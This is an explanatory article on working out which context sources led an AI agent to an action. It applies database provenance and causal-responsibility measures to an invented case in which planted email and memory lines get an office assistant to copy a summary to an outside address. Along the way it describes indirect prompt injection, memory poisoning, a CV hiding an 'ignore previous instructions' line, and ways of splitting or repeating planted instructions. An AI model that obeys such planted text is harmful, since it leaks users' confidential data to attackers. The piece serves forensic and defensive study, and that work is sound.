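# Tracing which context sources caused an AI agent's decisions

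## What an AI agent reads, what it does, and what injection changes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An office agent might read a person's email, look up a colleague's address, write a report and send it. It reads text from many sources, including the instructions of the company that built it, the user's request, emails, web pages, search results and notes stored during earlier work. Strangers wrote some of that text, and if one of them plants an instruction to forward confidential papers and the agent forwards them, someone has to work out afterwards which text led it to do so.

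Database researchers face a similar question when they ask which of many thousands of records produced a query's answer. They call this provenance, and their formal models of it can give exact answers because each operation in a query has a definition that a person can write down. An agent's decisions come from a neural network, and nobody has such a definition for them. Whether the database models still apply depends on how an agent takes in text and turns it into actions.

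### From predicting words to sending emails

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability to each possible next word: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", less to "your" and "that", and almost none to "of". The model predicts from its context, which is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. Models actually work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

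To generate a full response, software picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special token that ends the response. It may pick the most probable token or draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities. With random draws, the same context can lead to different outputs, so rerunning the model may not reproduce the decision someone is trying to reconstruct.

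According to Jurafsky and Martin, the only technical difference between a language model and an agent is that the agent's set of possible tokens also includes actions. A tool is a program the agent can call, such as a search engine or a mail client. An action, or tool call, is text in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in its arguments, for instance `send_email` with a recipient, a copy line and a body. The model only writes the call. The surrounding software recognises the format and runs the program. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, the software then appends the program's response to the conversation as a new message and invokes the model again. This cycle, the agent's loop, repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn.

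Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, write a run of the loop as a sequence of steps $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, where each step

$$s_i = \langle \text{tool}_i,\ \text{args}_i,\ \text{result}_i \rangle$$

records the tool, its arguments and what it returned. The context at step $i$ is then all the earlier inputs, outputs and written-out reasoning, joined end to end. So the context grows as the agent works, and a web page that came back at step 2 is still part of the input at step 9, unless the software has cut or condensed the history in between.

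Between conversations the model itself keeps nothing. Reading a context does not change its weights, the numbers that training has set, so whatever it picked up is gone when the conversation ends. Developers who want continuity add a memory, which is a store outside the model. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, reduce it to two operations. When a session $t$ ends, the software updates the store with a record $\tau_t$ of what happened:

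$$M_t = \text{write}(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

When the next request $x_{t+1}$ arrives, the software looks up whatever seems relevant,

$$c_{t+1} = \text{retrieve}(M_t, x_{t+1})$$

and joins the result to the request before the model runs. Writing is often more than saving. Depending on the product it may extract facts, merge notes or link them, so a stored note need not repeat the words of the page it came from.

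### One stream of text

For tracing, a source is an identifiable part of the context, such as one email, one tool result or one stored note. The software that assembles the context labels each message as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. These role labels separate the sources only partly, because they are tokens too. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how sources with different levels of trust end up in a single token sequence that passes through the same layers of the network, with no hard barrier between instructions and data.

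The arithmetic of prediction makes the consequence plain. Suppose an action consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the context is $c$. The probability that the model produces this action is

$$P(a \mid c) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(a_j \mid c, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

The whole of $c$ appears in every factor. When the model fills in the CC line of an email, it calculates each character using the user's request, the directory entry and a supplier's sales pitch, and no rule in the model allows only the user to influence that line. Every source can therefore in principle affect every later output. In practice, most text changes most of these probabilities by almost nothing, and the hard part is finding the text that mattered. A source can also affect outputs indirectly. For example, the model's summary of an email joins the context and can influence a later action after the email itself has dropped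 out.

Older software has this problem less. Attackers could once type a command into a web form and have the database execute it, an attack named SQL injection after the standard language for querying databases. The fix was to send the command and the typed-in values separately, so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way because inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

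Training can supply some of what the architecture lacks. OpenAI reports that models trained to rank instructions by the trust level of their source become more robust to planted instructions in tool outputs. But this is a learned tendency, and the wording of a text can override it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity, which role label surrounded a piece of text. They used identical web text under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. In a conversation about gardening, the classifiers assigned passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the labels removed and 85% with the entire conversation relabelled as user text, so how the text sounded mattered more than its label.

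The same experiments link this to behaviour. Models complied 61% of the time when forged reasoning was inserted into their context from outside. When Ye and colleagues had the forgeries rephrased to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, compliance fell to 10%. An investigator can therefore use role labels in a log to identify which channel a line came through, but the labels are poor evidence of how much the line influenced the model.

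### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent will later read, so that the agent acts on them. Unlike in direct injection, where the user types the malicious instruction, the user is innocent and the attacker may have no access to the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists browsing agents, the web-search features of chatbots, and small custom tools that watch a page for changes among the systems at risk. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants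 as well as human readers.

The model processes the planted line the same way it processes everything else it reads. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), the difference lies in authority, because instructions inside external content gain influence over the agent even though their source has no legitimate authority to direct it. Ordinarily, the user's request determines what the agent should do, and emails and search results supply the facts it needs to do it. After an injection, content that should have supplied facts determines what the agent does.

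A planted line can also be in the context without affecting what the agent does. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and the same distinction matters when investigating an incident. A suspicious line in the context may have caused the agent's action, but the agent may also have ignored it and acted on something else.

Memory can prolong the effect of an injection. Yang and colleagues describe an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent deceived by the email may leak just one invoice if it has no memory. If it does have memory, it may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, even after the email has left the context. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested such attacks on personal assistants that handle mail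 and calendars. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, the assistant stores the claim, and a later message meant for the colleague goes to the attacker. Across all the agents, the planted content got into memory about 98% of the time and went on to take effect about 60% of the time. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that commercial assistants are vulnerable too, with versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini storing fabricated memories from external content.

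### An office assistant and its copy line

A small invented example lets us compare tracing methods on equal terms. A user asks an office assistant to summarise the week's supplier emails and send the summary to the manager. Four context sources matter in this example.

| Label | Source | How it reached the context |
|---|---|---|
| U | The user's request | The user typed it |
| E | A supplier email with a planted line asking for summaries to be copied to an outside address | The mail tool returned it with the other supplier emails |
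| N | A stored note with a planted line asking for the same thing | The assistant saved it last week from a web page, and the memory software retrieved it for this task |
| D | The staff directory's entry for the manager | The directory tool returned it |

The assistant starts with U and N in its context. It calls the mail tool, which adds E, and then the directory tool, which adds D. Finally, it calls `send_email` with the manager's address, from D, in the recipient field, the summary in the body, and the outside address in the CC field.

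Now a stipulation. The assistant copies the outside address exactly when U is present together with at least one of E and N. In logical notation, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

$$\text{copy} = U \land (E \lor N)$$

Without the request the assistant sends nothing, and with the request but neither planted line it writes to the manager alone.

Real agents obey planted lines on some runs and not on others, as the 60% figure from Torres and colleagues suggests, and their behaviour can shift with the wording or order of the sources. The stipulated rule removes chance so that each method can be checked against a known answer. An actual investigator would not have the rule, only the context, the action and perhaps the ability to run the assistant again.

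### Four questions about one address

"Why is that address in the copy line?" sounds like a single question. It is at least four.

1. From which source did the assistant copy the address? This concerns the string of characters and the place it came from.
2. Which sources were enough? That is, which of them, without the rest, would still have led the assistant to put the address there?
3. Which sources made a difference? Here one takes a source away and asks whether the address would still have appeared.
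4. Which sources had the right to decide who receives the summary?

These questions can have different answers, even though "The email did it" could answer any of them. A source can make a difference without being copied. Cai and colleagues mention a planted instruction to run a certain tool if an email contains the word "urgent". That word determines whether the agent runs the tool, but it need not appear anywhere in the action. A source can also be enough to cause an action without making a difference. If two people each hold a key to the same door, either key is enough to open it, and the door can still be opened if one key is taken away.

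The right to decide differs most from the rest. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should ignore instructions in them unless the user, the developer or another higher-ranking instruction has delegated that authority. Whether anyone did so is a fact about permissions, which rerunning the assistant cannot reveal, because a source with no authority can affect the assistant as much as a source with plenty. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, similarly distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it. A tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything.

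## How databases record where a result came from

A database query takes tables of rows and returns another table. Researchers define an output row's provenance in several ways, because an input row can account for it in more than one sense. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) compares these definitions using a small travel portal with a table of agencies and a table of tours.

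| Agency row | Name | Phone | Home city |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | BayTours | 415-1200 | San Francisco |
| t2 | HarborCruz | 831-3000 | Santa Cruz |

| Tour row | Type | Destination | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| t3 | cable car | San Francisco | BayTours |
| t4 | bus | Santa Cruz | BayTours |
| t5 | boat | Santa Cruz | BayTours |
| t6 | boat | Monterey | BayTours |
| t7 | boat | Monterey | HarborCruz |
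| t8 | train | Carmel | HarborCruz |

Suppose someone wants the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. In relational algebra, the notation for such queries, this is

$$\pi_{\text{name, phone}}\big(\sigma_{\text{type} = \text{boat}}(\text{Agencies} \bowtie \text{Tours})\big).$$

The join ⋈ pairs each agency with its own tours. The selection σ keeps the pairs with a boat tour. The projection π keeps only the name and phone columns and merges identical rows. The result has two rows, (BayTours, 415-1200) and (HarborCruz, 831-3000). HarborCruz has one boat tour, so its row has an obvious explanation. BayTours has two, which the projection merged into one row.

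### Contributors, and sets that are enough

The lineage of an output row is the set of all input rows that contributed to it. For HarborCruz it is {t2, t7}, and for BayTours it is {t1, t5, t6}. Formally, for a single operator, the lineage is the largest set of input rows from which the operator produces exactly that output row, where every row in the set helps produce it. For a query with several operators, the lineage is found by tracing backwards through them and combining the resulting sets.

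From the lineage of BayTours alone, nobody could tell that one boat tour would have been enough. Why-provenance keeps that information. It rests on the idea of a witness, which is any part of the database that still yields the output row. If $I$ is the database, $Q$ the query and $t$ the output row, then

$$J \subseteq I \text{ is a witness for } t \quad\text{if}\quad t \in Q(J).$$

The set {t1, t5} is a witness for the BayTours row, and so is any larger set of rows that contains it, up to the entire database. Of the 256 possible subsets of the database's eight rows, 96 are witnesses, and most of them include irrelevant rows. Why-provenance therefore keeps only the witness basis, a smaller collection calculated step by step from the query. Each stored row starts with itself as its only witness. A join combines each witness from one side with each witness from the other, while a union or projection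 keeps the alternatives as separate witnesses. For BayTours this gives {{t1, t5}, {t1, t6}}. Cheney and colleagues prove that every witness contains a member of the witness basis, so each of the 96 contains at least one of these two sets.

The minimal witness basis drops any member that contains another member. The remaining members are minimal sufficient sets, meaning that each one reproduces the output but stops doing so if any row is removed. *Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021), a longer and more recent treatment, explains why the definition requires minimality rather than necessity. A row is necessary if every sufficient set contains it. For BayTours, only t1 is necessary, but t1 alone produces nothing because an agency without a boat tour does not appear in the result. When a result has alternative sufficient sets that share no rows, there may be no necessary rows.

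*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) uses "why-provenance" for the set of all contributing rows, which Cheney and colleagues call lineage. Its statement that why-provenance cannot separate alternatives is therefore about lineage.

### Where a value came from

Where-provenance is finer-grained than lineage and why-provenance, which concern whole rows. It lists the input locations from which the query copied each value, where a location is one column of one row. In SQL, the person writing the boat query must choose which table to take the name from. If they choose the agencies table, the query copies "HarborCruz" from the name column of t2 and the phone number from the same row. It copies nothing from t7, even though HarborCruz would not be in the result without t7.

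A row can thus contribute to a result without supplying any of the text in the output. For the queries discussed so far, Cheney and colleagues prove that every location in the where-provenance belongs to a row in the lineage, so any row that supplies text is also in the lineage.

### An algebra of "and" and "or"

How-provenance records how the input rows combined to produce a result. Green and colleagues arrived at it by noticing that database researchers had been doing the same calculation in several unrelated settings. Depending on the setting, researchers annotated each row with a number of copies, a logical condition under which the row exists, or a random event. They then used similar rules to work out the annotations of a query's output rows from those of its input rows.

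They therefore let the annotations come from any set $K$ that has an addition, a multiplication and two special elements 0 and 1. A table $R$ becomes a function that gives each possible row $t$ its annotation $R(t)$, with 0 for rows that are absent. The operators then work as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(R_1 \cup R_2)(t) &= R_1(t) + R_2(t) \\
(\pi_V R)(t) &= \textstyle\sum_{t'} R(t') \quad \text{over rows } t' \text{ that agree with } t \text{ on the columns } V \\
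(R_1 \bowtie R_2)(t) &= R_1(t_1) \cdot R_2(t_2) \quad \text{where } t_1, t_2 \text{ are the parts of } t \text{ from each table} \\
(\sigma_P R)(t) &= R(t) \cdot P(t) \quad \text{where } P(t) \text{ is 1 if } t \text{ meets the condition and 0 if not}
\end{aligned}
$$

Addition means that either input would be enough, and multiplication means that the query needs both. The BayTours row gets the expression t1·t5 + t1·t6, which equals t1·(t5 + t6).

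For this to work, $K$ has to be a commutative semiring. This means that the order and grouping of terms must not affect a sum or product, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 must change nothing, multiplying by 0 must give 0, and multiplication must distribute over addition. $K$ does not need subtraction or division. Green and colleagues prove that a list of standard identities of relational algebra, such as that unions can be taken in any order, holds for annotated tables exactly when $K$ is a commutative semiring.

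The most general annotations are polynomials. Give every input row its own variable and run the query with the variables left as they are, and each output row ends up with a polynomial whose coefficients are whole numbers. The central theorem of the paper is that this one calculation serves for all the others. Let $\bar R$ be the table with a variable on each row, and let $v$ replace each variable with the row's actual annotation in some commutative semiring $K$. Then

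$$q(R) = \mathrm{Eval}_v\big(q(\bar R)\big).$$

One can run the query once, store the polynomials, and decide later what to put in for the variables.

### Two rows with the same contributors

Green and colleagues show what the polynomials add with a table of three rows, p = (a, b, c), r = (d, b, e) and s = (f, g, e). Their query returns pairs of a first and a third entry, which it can form in two ways. It can take the first entry from one row and the third from a row with the same middle entry, or it can take both entries from one row and match that row with any row that has the same third entry. In both cases, a row can be matched with itself.

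The query produces the pair (d, e) three times. Row r joins with itself in both the first way and the second, which gives 2r², and it joins with s in the second way because both rows end in e, which adds rs. The polynomial is therefore 2r² + rs. By the same reasoning, the polynomial for (f, e) is 2s² + rs. Both pairs have the lineage {r, s}, but (d, e) can be derived from r alone and (f, e) from s alone.

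If the table holds five copies of r and one of s, then (d, e) appears 2·5² + 5·1 = 55 times in the result. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (Grädel and Tannen, 2018) lists several semirings for other purposes, including ones for cost and for access control.

| Reading | r | s | + means | · means | (d, e) | (f, e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 5 | 1 | add | multiply | 55 | 7 |
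| Trust | no | yes | or | and | no | yes |
| Lowest cost | 5 | 1 | smaller of the two | add | 6 | 2 |
| Clearance needed | secret | public | lower of the two | higher of the two | secret | public |

A coefficient of 2 means that a term is added to itself. This changes the number of copies but not whether a result is trusted. The cost reading adds a row's cost each time a derivation uses the row. The trust reading gives different results for (f, e) and (d, e) when only s is trusted, even though the same rows contribute to both, because (f, e) has a derivation that uses only trusted rows and (d, e) does not.

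The simpler notions follow from the polynomial by discarding detail. Ignoring the coefficients and exponents of 2r² + rs leaves the witness basis {{r}, {r, s}}. Removing {r, s} because it contains {r} leaves the minimal witness basis {{r}}. Taking the union of the sets in the full witness basis gives the lineage {r, s}. None of these steps can be undone. For example, someone who has only {{r}} can't recover the lineage, because {{r}} doesn't include s.

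Where-provenance does not fit into this scheme. Cheney and colleagues prove this with a table whose only row is (1, 1), in columns A and B, and a query that swaps the column names. The output row is identical to the input row and has the same annotation in every semiring. But the value now in column A came from column B, and an annotation on the whole row cannot record that.

### The copy line as a query result

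If we treat the office assistant's rule, U ∧ (E ∨ N), as a query and the sources as its input rows, the copy line has the same structure as the BayTours row. The user's request U takes the place of the agency, and the supplier email E and the stored note N take the place of the boat tours.

| Notion | Copy line |
|---|---|
| Lineage | {U, E, N} |
| Why-provenance | {{U, E}, {U, N}} |
| How-provenance | U·(E + N) |
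| Where-provenance | E and N |

The directory entry D does not appear, although it supplied the manager's address for the recipient field of the same email. Each field of an action therefore needs its own provenance. U is in the lineage but not in the where-provenance because the user never mentioned the outside address. The where-provenance includes both E and N because each contains that address and could have supplied it.

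The polynomial also shows what would happen if sources were missing. Setting E to 0 leaves U·N, so the address stays. Removing the address requires breaking both minimal sufficient sets, by deleting either U or both E and N. Database researchers call this the view deletion problem. The smallest deletion is easy to find here, but Cheney and colleagues report that finding it is NP-hard (no known method is fast in all cases) for queries that combine joins with projections or unions. The polynomial alone does not determine how much of a cause E is when removing it changes nothing.

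Grädel and Tannen mention deciding how much to trust an output as one use of provenance. For the copy line, write 1 for a trusted source and 0 for an untrusted one, and read addition as "or" and multiplication as "and". If only the user is trusted, then

$$U \cdot (E + N) = 1 \cdot (0 + 0) = 0,$$

so every way of arriving at the copy line depends on an untrusted source. Now suppose the company that built the assistant had also instructed it to send summaries to this address, which belongs to an archiving service. Call this instruction A and trust it. The polynomial gains an alternative:

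$$U \cdot (E + N + A) = 1 \cdot (0 + 0 + 1) = 1.$$

The address now has a derivation from trusted sources alone, so it would have been there without the planted lines. Those lines may still have had an effect, since U·E and U·N are still in the polynomial. Somebody also has to decide before the calculation which sources get a 1 and which get a 0.

### The query has to be known

All these calculations follow the operators of a query, so they require the query to be known. They can also depend on how somebody wrote it. Cheney and colleagues take a table with the rows t = (1, 2), t′ = (1, 3) and t″ = (4, 2), and two queries. Q returns every row. Q′ returns every row for which the table has a row with the same first entry. Each row meets that condition by itself, so Q and Q′ return the same rows from any table. Yet the provenance of the output row (1, 2) differs:

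| Notion | Under Q | Under Q′ |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {t} | {t, t′} |
| Witness basis | {{t}} | {{t}, {t, t′}} |
| Minimal witness basis | {{t}} | {{t}} |
| Polynomial | t | t² + t·t′ |
| Where-provenance of the value 1 | t | t and t′ |

Only the minimal witness basis is the same for equivalent queries. Cheney and colleagues prove this for all queries built from selection, projection, join, renaming and union. It holds because minimal witnesses depend only on what a query returns when given parts of the database, not on how the query is written.

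Glavic corrects the earlier survey's claim about polynomials. Q and Q′ agree only if one ignores duplicates. If duplicates count, Q′ returns (1, 2) twice, since t can pair with itself and with t′. Setting both variables to 1 in t² + t·t′ gives this count. Queries that return the same rows the same number of times always have the same polynomials, so the polynomial does depend on what the query computes, under a stricter standard of agreement than Cheney and colleagues used.

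Where-provenance can also be made independent of how a query is worded, by combining the locations found under all equivalent queries. DBNotes, a system for managing notes attached to data, offers this as an option. The result is less precise because, as Glavic observes, it in effect includes every input location with the same value. For the copy line, that would amount to searching the context for the address.

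Dependence on wording is sometimes useful because, as Glavic points out, a programmer looking for a mistake in a query wants to know which part of that particular query produced the bad row. With an AI agent, however, it is a serious obstacle. A second assistant might follow the rule U·(E + N + E·D), which adds a redundant route through the directory entry. That route requires E, which is already enough alongside U, so this assistant behaves exactly like the first one under all sixteen combinations of the four sources. Its minimal sufficient sets are still {U, E} and {U, N}, but its lineage includes D.

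Removing sources and checking the copy line cannot distinguish these two assistants. An investigator who can only run the assistant may therefore be able to find the minimal sufficient sets, but not the lineage or the polynomial, which depend on internal structure that nobody has written down. Even finding the minimal sets could take many runs, because four sources can be combined in sixteen ways and forty in about a trillion.

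### When more input takes a result away

The core theory is also limited to positive queries, which combine rows by selection, projection, join, renaming and union but never test whether something is absent. Such queries are monotone, meaning that adding input never removes an output already obtained. If {U, E} is enough to produce an output, so is every set that contains it. A few minimal sets can therefore represent all the witnesses.

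If we add a security notice W, which tells the assistant never to copy outside addresses, and the assistant obeys it, {U, E} is still enough to produce the copy line but {U, E, W} is not. The copy line therefore now depends partly on the absence of W. Glavic illustrates the difficulty of tracking absences with set difference, which returns the rows of one table that are missing from another. Each output row depends on the absence of a matching row from the second table, and a table with five columns of 64-bit integers has 2³²⁰ possible rows. Even more texts could have been in an agent's context, so in practice one can only track absences that someone thought of in advance.

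One way to extend the theory is to add a restricted subtraction called monus, written ⊖. The result of $x \ominus y$ is the smallest $z$ for which $x \le y + z$. For numbers of copies this is ordinary subtraction that stops at zero, and for truth values it is "x and not y". The copy line becomes (U·(E + N)) ⊖ W. If a later message T withdraws the notice, it becomes

$$(U \cdot (E + N)) \ominus (W \ominus T),$$

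and the address is back. T has contributed by removing an obstacle. In a matching database example, Glavic shows that the older definition of lineage misses such a contribution, because the inner difference returns no rows for it to trace.

Grädel and Tannen instead rewrite a formula until "not" applies only to single facts, then give each fact separate variables for its presence and absence. If $\overline{W}$ stands for the absence of the notice, the copy line becomes U·(E + N)·($\overline{W}$ + T). The absence of the notice and the presence of its withdrawal now appear as alternatives, alongside the ordinary sources.

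Totals and averages cause a different problem because they can't be computed until the variables have values. Suppose a query adds up a column with the values 3 and 5, and the two rows carry the variables x₁ and x₂. With two copies of the first row and three of the second, the sum is 21; with one and two copies, it is 13. Glavic describes an extension that stores the sum as a formula pairing each value with its variable. Conditions on such totals, which SQL expresses with the keyword HAVING, are even harder to handle. An example is a query for cities with at least two boat tours.

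*Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for these conditions that works in every commutative semiring with a monus. Earlier work had left the comparison as an unevaluated symbol, which was little use for calculating a probability, for example. The new method annotates the output according to which rows in a group might be present. For an agent, a rule of this kind might be to copy the address if at least two of three notes contain that instruction. The same rule can be written without counting, as E·N + E·M + N·M. Sen and colleagues prove that their method agrees with this kind of rewriting for conditions on a count, provided the semiring obeys two further laws.

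They also checked their proofs by computer and corrected published mistakes in the process. One paper had wrongly claimed that multiplication distributes over monus for polynomials. The claim fails because (x + y)·(x ⊖ y) is x² + xy, while (x + y)·x ⊖ (x + y)·y is only x².

Queries can also be recursive, feeding their results back in as input, as an agent does when it reads its own earlier output. A result may then have infinitely many derivations, some of them circular. Green and colleagues handle this by allowing infinite sums. The number of sets of input facts remains finite, but there can be far too many for a person to read, and many may be nearly the same. Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, look for a few explanations that differ as much as possible, measuring the difference between two explanations by the number of facts that appear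 in only one of them. The problem is NP-hard, and their exact method was practical for up to three explanations. A faster method guarantees at least half the best possible total difference, came close to the best in their tests, and usually finished in well under a second. An agent whose context contained fifty emails with the same planted line would need something similar, since it would have fifty minimal sufficient sets that differed only in which email they included.

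### Recording during the run, or reconstructing afterwards

Cheney and colleagues distinguish two ways to obtain provenance. An eager system records it during execution by attaching annotations to the input and carrying them through every operator. This takes time and storage, and someone has to modify the system first, but the provenance remains available even after the source data is gone. DBNotes, for example, attaches a note to every value recording its address, and the notes travel with the value from one database to the next.

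A lazy system calculates provenance only when somebody asks for it, using the source data, the output and the query. WHIPS, a data warehouse system, generates a reverse query to find lineage this way. To trace the BayTours row, it repeats the join, keeps only boat tours with the name BayTours and the phone number 415-1200, and splits the two resulting pairs back into t1, t5 and t6. This method doesn't slow down the original query, but it fails if the source data has changed or disappeared.

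Glavic gives the example of Bob, a bank's database administrator, who adds $10,000 to each of his two overdrawn accounts, then takes the $20,000 back in tiny amounts from all accounts. To hide this, he selects his accounts by balance, state and age rather than by his identity number. The bank's audit log contains both commands word for word, but nobody can tell from the log alone that the first command affected only Bob's accounts. Establishing that requires either provenance recorded at the time or a copy of the accounts from before the change.

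Reconstruction can also credit a rule that didn't produce the result. Cheney and colleagues describe SPIDER, a lazy tool for debugging rules that move data from one database to another. In their example, one rule copies the pair (1, 2) into the target. Another rule requires only that the target contain some pair starting with 1. Run alone, it would use a placeholder for the second entry. SPIDER lists both rules as explanations because (1, 2) satisfies both, although the second rule could not have produced the 2.

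The same choice arises with the office assistant. Software could label U, E, N and D as they enter the context, but a language model has no rule for passing labels from input to output, as a join does. Giving every output all four labels would be safe, but it would put D in the provenance of the copy line. Alternatively, an investigator could save the context and run the assistant again with some sources left out. If the address still appears with only U and N, then N was enough, but it may have played no part in the original run, where E was also present.

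## What makes a source a cause, and how much of one

Under the but-for test, a source is a cause of an action if the action would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. In the office assistant example, the leak would not have happened without the user's request U, but removing only the supplier email E or only the stored note N would not have prevented it. By this test, the user caused the leak and neither planted line did.

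The test fails here because of overdetermination. Given the request, each planted line would have been enough, so removing one changes nothing. E is not necessary, because N would have the same effect, and it is not sufficient, because nothing happens without U. Dyrkolbotn (2017) names the status of such factors as one of the key challenges in explaining a complex event in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*.

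### Removing something else first

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that handles this. They describe a situation using variables, each with its own equation, and study what happens when someone sets one variable by hand and recalculates the rest. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Each passes the but-for test if the fire needed both, but neither passes if either was enough. In that second case, the fire would still depend on the lightning if the arsonist dropped no match, so the original definition counts the lightning as an actual cause.

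Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, adapted the idea to databases. With a context $C$ in place of the database, their definition says that a source $s$ is an actual cause of an action if there is a set $\Gamma$ of other sources such that

$$C \setminus \Gamma \text{ still produces the action, but } C \setminus (\Gamma \cup \{s\}) \text{ does not.}$$

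The set $\Gamma$ is called a contingency set. If it can be empty, $s$ passes the but-for test and is a counterfactual cause. For the copy line, U is a counterfactual cause. E and N are actual causes, with contingency sets {N} and {E} respectively. The directory entry D is not a cause, because no contingency makes it decisive.

Before applying the definition, an investigator has to divide the items into suspects and background. Only suspects can be causes or belong to a contingency set, so the division can change whether an item counts as a cause. If the investigator treats the assistant's memory as background, N always stays in place. The address then appears with or without E, so E is no longer a cause.

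### Responsibility

Meliou and colleagues also grade causes. The responsibility of a cause is

$$\rho_s = \frac{1}{1 + \min_\Gamma |\Gamma|},$$

where $\Gamma$ ranges over the contingency sets for $s$. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. U has responsibility 1, and E and N have 1/2 each, because one other source must go before either becomes decisive.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* introduces the formula with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters in the majority has responsibility 1. The definition deliberately leaves out intentions and alternative courses of action, so it does not measure moral responsibility. For example, a user who innocently asks for a summary scores 1, while the attacker's email scores 1/2.

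Responsibility works better for ranking a long list of causes. Meliou and colleagues asked a film database for the genres of all films by directors named Burton, and the answer included "Musical", which would surprise anyone thinking of Tim Burton's gothic films. *Sweeney Todd*, the one musical he directed, has responsibility 1/3, because it becomes decisive once two other directors named Burton are removed. *Manon Lescaut*, by Humphrey Burton, has responsibility 1/5, because two of his other musicals must be removed as well. The three directors also score 1/3, so they appear near the top of the list, where the user can see that the surname was ambiguous.

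### Dividing one total

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, use it to divide a query result among database rows. For an agent, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the sources in $S$ produce the action and 0 if they do not. Add the sources one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of a source is the average change in $v$ when that source arrives:

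$$\text{Shapley}(s) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \big( v(\sigma_s \cup \{s\}) - v(\sigma_s) \big).$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\sigma$ of the $n$ sources, and $\sigma_s$ is the set of sources that arrive before $s$. D never changes anything, so its value is 0 and we can leave it out. The other three can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Source that completes the copy line |
|---|---|
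| U, E, N | E |
| U, N, E | N |
| E, U, N | U |
| E, N, U | U |
| N, U, E | U |
| N, E, U | U |

U is decisive in four orders out of six and gets 2/3. E and N get 1/6 each.

These values add up to 1, while the responsibilities add up to 2. Responsibility depends only on the smallest contingency set, so it measures how much else would have to be removed before this source mattered. The Shapley value divides a fixed total among the sources by averaging each source's effect over every stage at which it could arrive. It is the only division that satisfies a short list of axioms, including that the shares add up to the total. It also works when $v$ is a probability, as it would be for a real agent that obeys planted lines only some of the time. Livshits and colleagues point out that responsibility was designed for yes-or-no results and has no clear extension to numbers.

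When a total is shared out among the sources, an attacker who repeats the same instruction reduces their own share. With $k$ planted lines, any one of which is enough, U gets $k/(k+1)$ and each planted line gets $1/(k(k+1))$. If fifty emails carry the line, the user's share is about 98% and the emails together get about 2%. An investigator who counts everything the attacker wrote as one source gets 1/2 for the user and 1/2 for the attacker. One who treats the user's request as background gets 1/50 for each email, which is also its responsibility. The shares therefore mean little unless the investigator states how they divided the context and which parts were under suspicion.

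*Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) argues that the axioms do not settle how to measure responsibility in databases, because they were written for games. When the four axioms are restated for yes-or-no queries, only two are clearly desirable. The paper holds that there is no single valid measure of responsibility and proposes a family of scores. An item's score is the sum of the weights of the minimal sufficient sets that contain it, and each set's weight depends on its size. If the weight is one divided by the size, U scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and E and N score 1/2 each. If the attacker sent fifty copies of the planted email, or any other number, each copy would still score 1/2.

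### An instruction in two pieces

An attacker can also split an instruction across sources. Suppose a web page X gives an outside address for the company's archive, and a calendar invitation Y asks for every summary to be copied to the archive. The assistant sends the summary to that address only if it has U, X and Y. The but-for test works because removing any of the three prevents the leak. Each has responsibility 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3. In practice, an investigator who finds one decisive source may stop looking for the others.

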